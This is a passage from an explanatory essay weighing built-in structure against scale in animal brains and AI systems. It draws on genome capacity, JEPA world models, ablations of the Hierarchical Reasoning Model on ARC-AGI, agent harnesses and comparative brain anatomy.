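10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The human genome holds only about 6 × 10⁹ bits, some 600,000 times too few to list every connection in the human brain. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. At 9 bits per synapse, listing its connections takes 63,000 bits, and its genome can hold about 200 million.

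The genome of an animal with a large brain must therefore contain rules for wiring it. A rule such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can wire a brain of any size. Zador suspects that the genome's limited size is an advantage, because it favours general rules over solutions that fit only one situation. Our genome could have been longer, since one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours.

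Inherited rules can produce specific behaviour. Different species of deer mice dig different burrows, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs like its biological parents. In other cases, the genome provides the means of learning. Young rats form "place cells", neurons that become active in particular locations, the first time they explore outside the nest. They inherit the ability to map their surroundings but have to learn the layout of each place.

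The structure of the visual cortex partly inspired the convolutional network, Zador's main example of built-in wiring in AI. Suppose a layer has one unit for each pixel of a 100-by-100 image. If every unit connects to every pixel, the layer has 100 million weights. A convolutional layer can instead apply the same nine weights to each 3-by-3 patch. This builds in the assumption that a useful pattern, such as an edge, looks the same wherever it appears.

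In 2024 Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and two colleagues tested the idea of a narrow genome. They trained a small network to generate the weights of a larger one, compressing those weights by several orders of magnitude. On some tasks, the generated networks performed almost as well before any training as fully trained networks did. On harder tasks, they also learned related problems better. However, the compressed rules came from networks that had already learned the task, so the experiment shows that a few rules can pass on an ability but doesn't show where the ability has to come from.

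Built-in wiring may also matter less as the amount of training data grows. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google cut images into squares and gave them to a transformer, which has no built-in preference for neighbouring pixels. It did worse than convolutional networks of similar size after training on 1.3 million images, but better after training on about 300 million. During training, it learned which squares were close together. Three years later, Samuel Smith and colleagues at DeepMind found that convolutional networks could match such transformers when trained with similar amounts of data and computation.

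So convolution mostly reduced the amount of training data needed, and engineers can often collect more data instead. A newly hatched chick can't look at 300 million pictures before it follows its mother, so built-in wiring is much more valuable to an animal than to an engineer.

### A separate world model

LeCun wants networks to learn a world model from video. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next video frame. If a camera pans across a forest, no network can predict each leaf. LeCun and Manyika discuss a parallel in physics, where the gas law predicts pressure from temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules.

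His joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, therefore predicts a summary of what is missing and not the pixels themselves. Software hides part of a video. An encoder, E, turns the visible part, x, into lists of numbers. A predictor, P, uses these to guess the lists that describe the hidden part, y. A second encoder, E′, sees the whole video and supplies the right answer. Training reduces the difference

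error = |P(E(x)) − E′(y)|

This network can reduce its error to zero without learning anything. If both encoders output zero for every video, the predictor only has to output zero as well. LeCun calls this collapse. One remedy is to leave E′ out of gradient descent and make its weights a slowly updated average of E's past weights. The outputs of E′ then change too slowly for the two encoders to settle easily on a constant output.

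V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025 while LeCun still worked there, is the best-known system of this kind. According to the paper's summary, reproduced in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, the network first trained on more than a million hours of internet video. A version for robots then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to learn how an arm's movements change the scene. It could pick up and place objects in two laboratories from which it had no training data.

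The robot plans from a photograph of the desired result. A search procedure uses V-JEPA 2 to predict the results of many sequences of arm movements, compares each prediction with the encoded photograph, and improves the most promising sequences. The robot makes the first movement, looks again and repeats the process. In published tests, it succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts at moving a cup and 65 per cent at moving a box. Octo, a robot model that imitates demonstrations, succeeded in 15 and 10 per cent. But the researchers gave V-JEPA 2 photographs of intermediate stages, such as the arm holding the cup, so people did part of the planning.

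An earlier V-JEPA also did well on a test that psychologists use with infants, who look longer at impossible events. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues showed it pairs of videos, one of which broke a physical rule, for example by having an object vanish behind a screen. They counted the model as right if its prediction error was larger for the impossible video. It was right for 98 per cent of the pairs in one collection, but for fewer than 70 per cent in two others. Models that predicted pixels, and language models that accept video, were close to chance. These models differed in other ways too, but the result suggests that what a model is trained to predict matters. On a harder set of videos, which Meta released with V-JEPA 2, the video models of the time scored roughly at chance, while people were nearly always right.

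Later work has mainly made such networks easier to train. In November 2025 Randall Balestriero and LeCun published a method that prevents collapse by making the encoder spread its outputs evenly, without a second, slower encoder. In 2026 they and three colleagues used it to train a world model with only about 15 million parameters, which planned well in several simulated tasks. This is still far from a rat's abilities, as LeCun's remarks in July imply. General models such as Astra and Opus 5.5 also control robot arms in simulation without a JEPA, but nobody seems to have compared the two approaches on the same tasks with the same data.

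Rao and colleagues want to separate the part of a system that predicts from the part that acts, so that the same predictions can serve many tasks. They argue that a language model can write "This avocado is soft" but has never pressed one and felt it give. Before a movement, an animal's motor areas send a copy of the command to other regions, which can then anticipate the resulting sensation. Recordings from mice show signs of the coming movement in almost every part of the cortex. This supports a close connection between prediction and action, but it is hardly evidence for keeping the two in separate modules. The proposal still needs to be tested by training a system built this way and comparing it with an ordinary one.

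Go better shows how much planning with a model can add. In 2017 DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 points when its network worked with a search procedure, and at 3,055 when the same network just chose the move it rated highest. On that scale, the network alone should beat the full program less than once in 100,000 games.

Making a network larger can provide some of this advantage. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained transformers on ten million chess games in which a conventional chess program had evaluated the moves. The largest, with 270 million parameters, reached grandmaster level in fast games against people without searching, and smaller versions trained on the same data were weaker. But the chess program had searched to produce its evaluations, so the network learned from the results of another system's planning.

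### Slow and fast modules

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which Guan Wang and colleagues published in June 2025, shows how easily a comparison can lead people to credit the wrong part of a model. The researchers took inspiration from brain regions that work at different speeds. A low-level module updates many times while a high-level module stays fixed. The high-level module then updates and gives the low-level one a new starting point. The model has 27 million parameters.

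Its best-known result was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers reported a score of 40 per cent, higher than the scores of some far larger language models. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, measured 32 per cent on puzzles it had kept private, still a remarkable score for such a small network.

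ARC Prize then changed the model one part at a time. When it replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of about the same size, the score stayed within about five percentage points, so the hierarchy had contributed little. An outer loop that fed the model's answer back to it for improvement mattered much more. One round of refinement added 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled the score.

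The model also depended on training with the examples from the puzzles it had to solve. When ARC Prize trained it on those examples alone, it still scored 31 per cent, compared with 41 per cent after the full training, so it had learned rather little about solving puzzles in general. A person works out the rule from the examples on the spot, without such training.

In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published an even smaller design, a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its answer. It scored about 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. On difficult sudokus, it did better than a version with two networks, and adding layers made the results worse, probably because it had only about 1,000 training puzzles. These experiments count against a brain-like hierarchy and against size alone, but they support recurrence, which the Sokoban agent also used to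 improve its plans before moving.

Large models made the same kind of gain in a different way. GPT-4o solved about 5 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 and o3 about 53 per cent, although their pretraining loss was almost the same. The main known difference is that reinforcement learning had taught o3 to write out long chains of reasoning, which gave it many more steps to revise an answer.

### Programs around a language model

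Organisation is easier to add outside the network. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes "agent harnesses", programs such as Claude Code and Codex that break large projects into tasks a model can handle. Because a harness leaves the model's parameters unchanged, researchers can measure exactly what it adds.

In 2024 John Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on 300 real faults in published software. When a search program simply put possibly relevant files in the model's input, the model repaired 2.7 per cent of the faults. When it could run ordinary computer commands, see the results and change course, it repaired 11 per cent. With SWE-agent, a set of searching and editing tools they designed for language models, it repaired 18 per cent.

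Search can also make a large difference. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to get 24. In 2023 Shunyu Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved 4 per cent of a set of hard games when it wrote out one line of reasoning. It solved 74 per cent when a program had it propose several partial solutions, judge which were promising and continue from those. The program, rather than the model, kept the partial solutions separate and decided when to return to them.

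Trying again helps if something can check the answers. In 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues had an open model from DeepSeek attempt each of a set of software repairs up to 250 times. It solved 15.9 per cent on the first attempt and 56 per cent within 250 attempts. Without tests that identify the correct repair, a user would have to find it among as many as 250 attempts. An animal can't rely on repeated attempts either when a mistake, such as a missed jump, would kill it.

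An external memory can hold skills. Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023, used GPT-4 to play the game Minecraft by writing short programs. When a program worked, Voyager stored it in a library and could reuse it later in more complicated ones. Without the library, its progress levelled off. The library also helped in a new Minecraft world, although GPT-4's parameters never changed. This partly answers the objection that written notes can't contain skills, but it works because a Minecraft skill can be written as code, and nobody can yet store a skill like a dog's sense of balance that way.

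Critics can fairly say that the programmer, not the network, organised these systems, as Rohrer said of tree search. That matters for the claim about what networks learn, but less for a comparison with animals. A rat's memory of a maze counts as part of its intelligence even though it relies on the hippocampus. It is therefore fair to compare whole systems, provided the program doesn't contain the solution.

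Newer models also need less help from the surrounding program. In 2025 the SWE-agent team released a version of about 100 lines that offered little more than ordinary computer commands, and Claude Sonnet 4 repaired about 65 per cent of a related set of faults with it. In February 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported that Claude Code and Codex did not significantly outperform its own simpler programs on its tasks. Models now learn in training some of what the early programs supplied, such as how to decide what to inspect and when to start again. They still need the loop, in which a program runs each command and returns the result to the model.

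### Brains of different sizes

Evidence from biology may favour organisation. *Beyond scaling* (Werbos and Wack, 2026) divides brains into four levels, rodent, primate, human and cetacean (whales and dolphins), and argues that no lineage reached a higher level just by adding more of what it already had. On this account, rodents learn only from their own experience, while primates also learn by watching, with the help of mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey acts and when it sees another do the same. Human neurons have unusually few of certain ion channels, the pores that carry electrical signals, which may save energy for long-distance connections. Whales lack the layer of cortex that receives most input in land mammals.

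Across 59 mammal species, the volume of white matter, which contains the long-distance connections, grows as the volume of grey matter to the power of 1.23, so a brain with ten times as much grey matter has about 17 times as much white matter. Large brains can't keep all their parts equally well connected. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* compares 14 primate species whose brains vary 350-fold in size, and finds sparser long-range connections and more local clusters in the larger ones. Size and organisation change together, so comparing species can't separate their effects.

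The link between these levels and learning is much weaker. Rats do learn from others, and come to prefer food they have smelled on another rat's breath. The bumblebees in Chittka's 2017 experiment learned to move the ball more efficiently after watching another bee do it. Gifted dogs learn names by overhearing people, though the four levels don't include dogs. Language models learn mainly from what people have written, which is close to the opposite of learning only from one's own experience, yet Werbos and Wack say that most current AI copies the rodent design.

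They "decline to rank cognition" and say they are ranking only architectures. They add that human IQ scores rose by about 30 points during the twentieth century without any biological change in the brain, and that a language model's abilities often depend more on its training text than on its architecture. Their hierarchy therefore can't establish that a network needs a primate's wiring to do what a primate does.

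Other comparisons suggest a smaller role for organisation. *A cerebellar substrate for cognition evolved multiple times independently in mammals* reports that primates with a relatively large outer part of the cerebellum do better on a general measure of cognition. This is a correlation, and the species differ in many other ways. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* notes that primates have almost all the same brain structures and cell types as mice. That fits Zador's view that the step from mouse to human needed no new principle, although the same parts in new proportions may work very differently.

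Selective breeding comes closer to testing the effect of brain size. In 2013 Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for larger or smaller brains relative to their bodies. After two generations the brains differed in relative size by about 9 per cent, and the larger-brained females were better at learning to tell two symbols from four. The larger-brained males showed no such advantage. Breeding may also have changed how the brains were wired, but it did not add a new brain part.

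### Organisation that networks learn

Richard Sutton defended the opposite view in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own ideas about thinking into AI systems, make some progress, and then lose to general methods that use more computation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, makes a similar case from experience in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Abilities such as learning from examples in the input or reasoning in steps appeared as models got better at predicting text, without developers designing them as separate parts. Nobody could tell beforehand how good the predictions had to be.

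Researchers can sometimes identify the mechanisms a network has learned. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied pairs of transformer components that work together to continue repeated sequences. The first component marks each token with the one before it. The second finds an earlier place where the current token occurred and copies what followed it. If "Daphne Barrington" appeared earlier in a text, these components help the model produce "Barrington" after the next "Daphne". This small memory system forms quite suddenly during training, without any engineer designing it.

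But a transformer with one layer can't form the components in this way, because they need a second layer that uses the output of the first. They also need the transformer's ability to use information from earlier tokens, which fits Rothschild's point that successful learning depends on the right architecture.

The results that favour general networks are mostly about how to solve a problem. Transformers learned which parts of an image are neighbours, an ordinary transformer nearly matched the two-speed hierarchy, and coding models took over decisions that programmers had once made. The evidence for added organisation mostly concerns what information a network can reach and how many steps it can take. LSTMs fell further behind transformers as computation grew, a model without retrieval could not use a fact it had stored in the opposite direction from the one it needed, and AlphaGo Zero lost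 most of its strength without search. A larger network may learn how to use a memory, but it can't recall a past experience that is preserved in neither its parameters nor its input.
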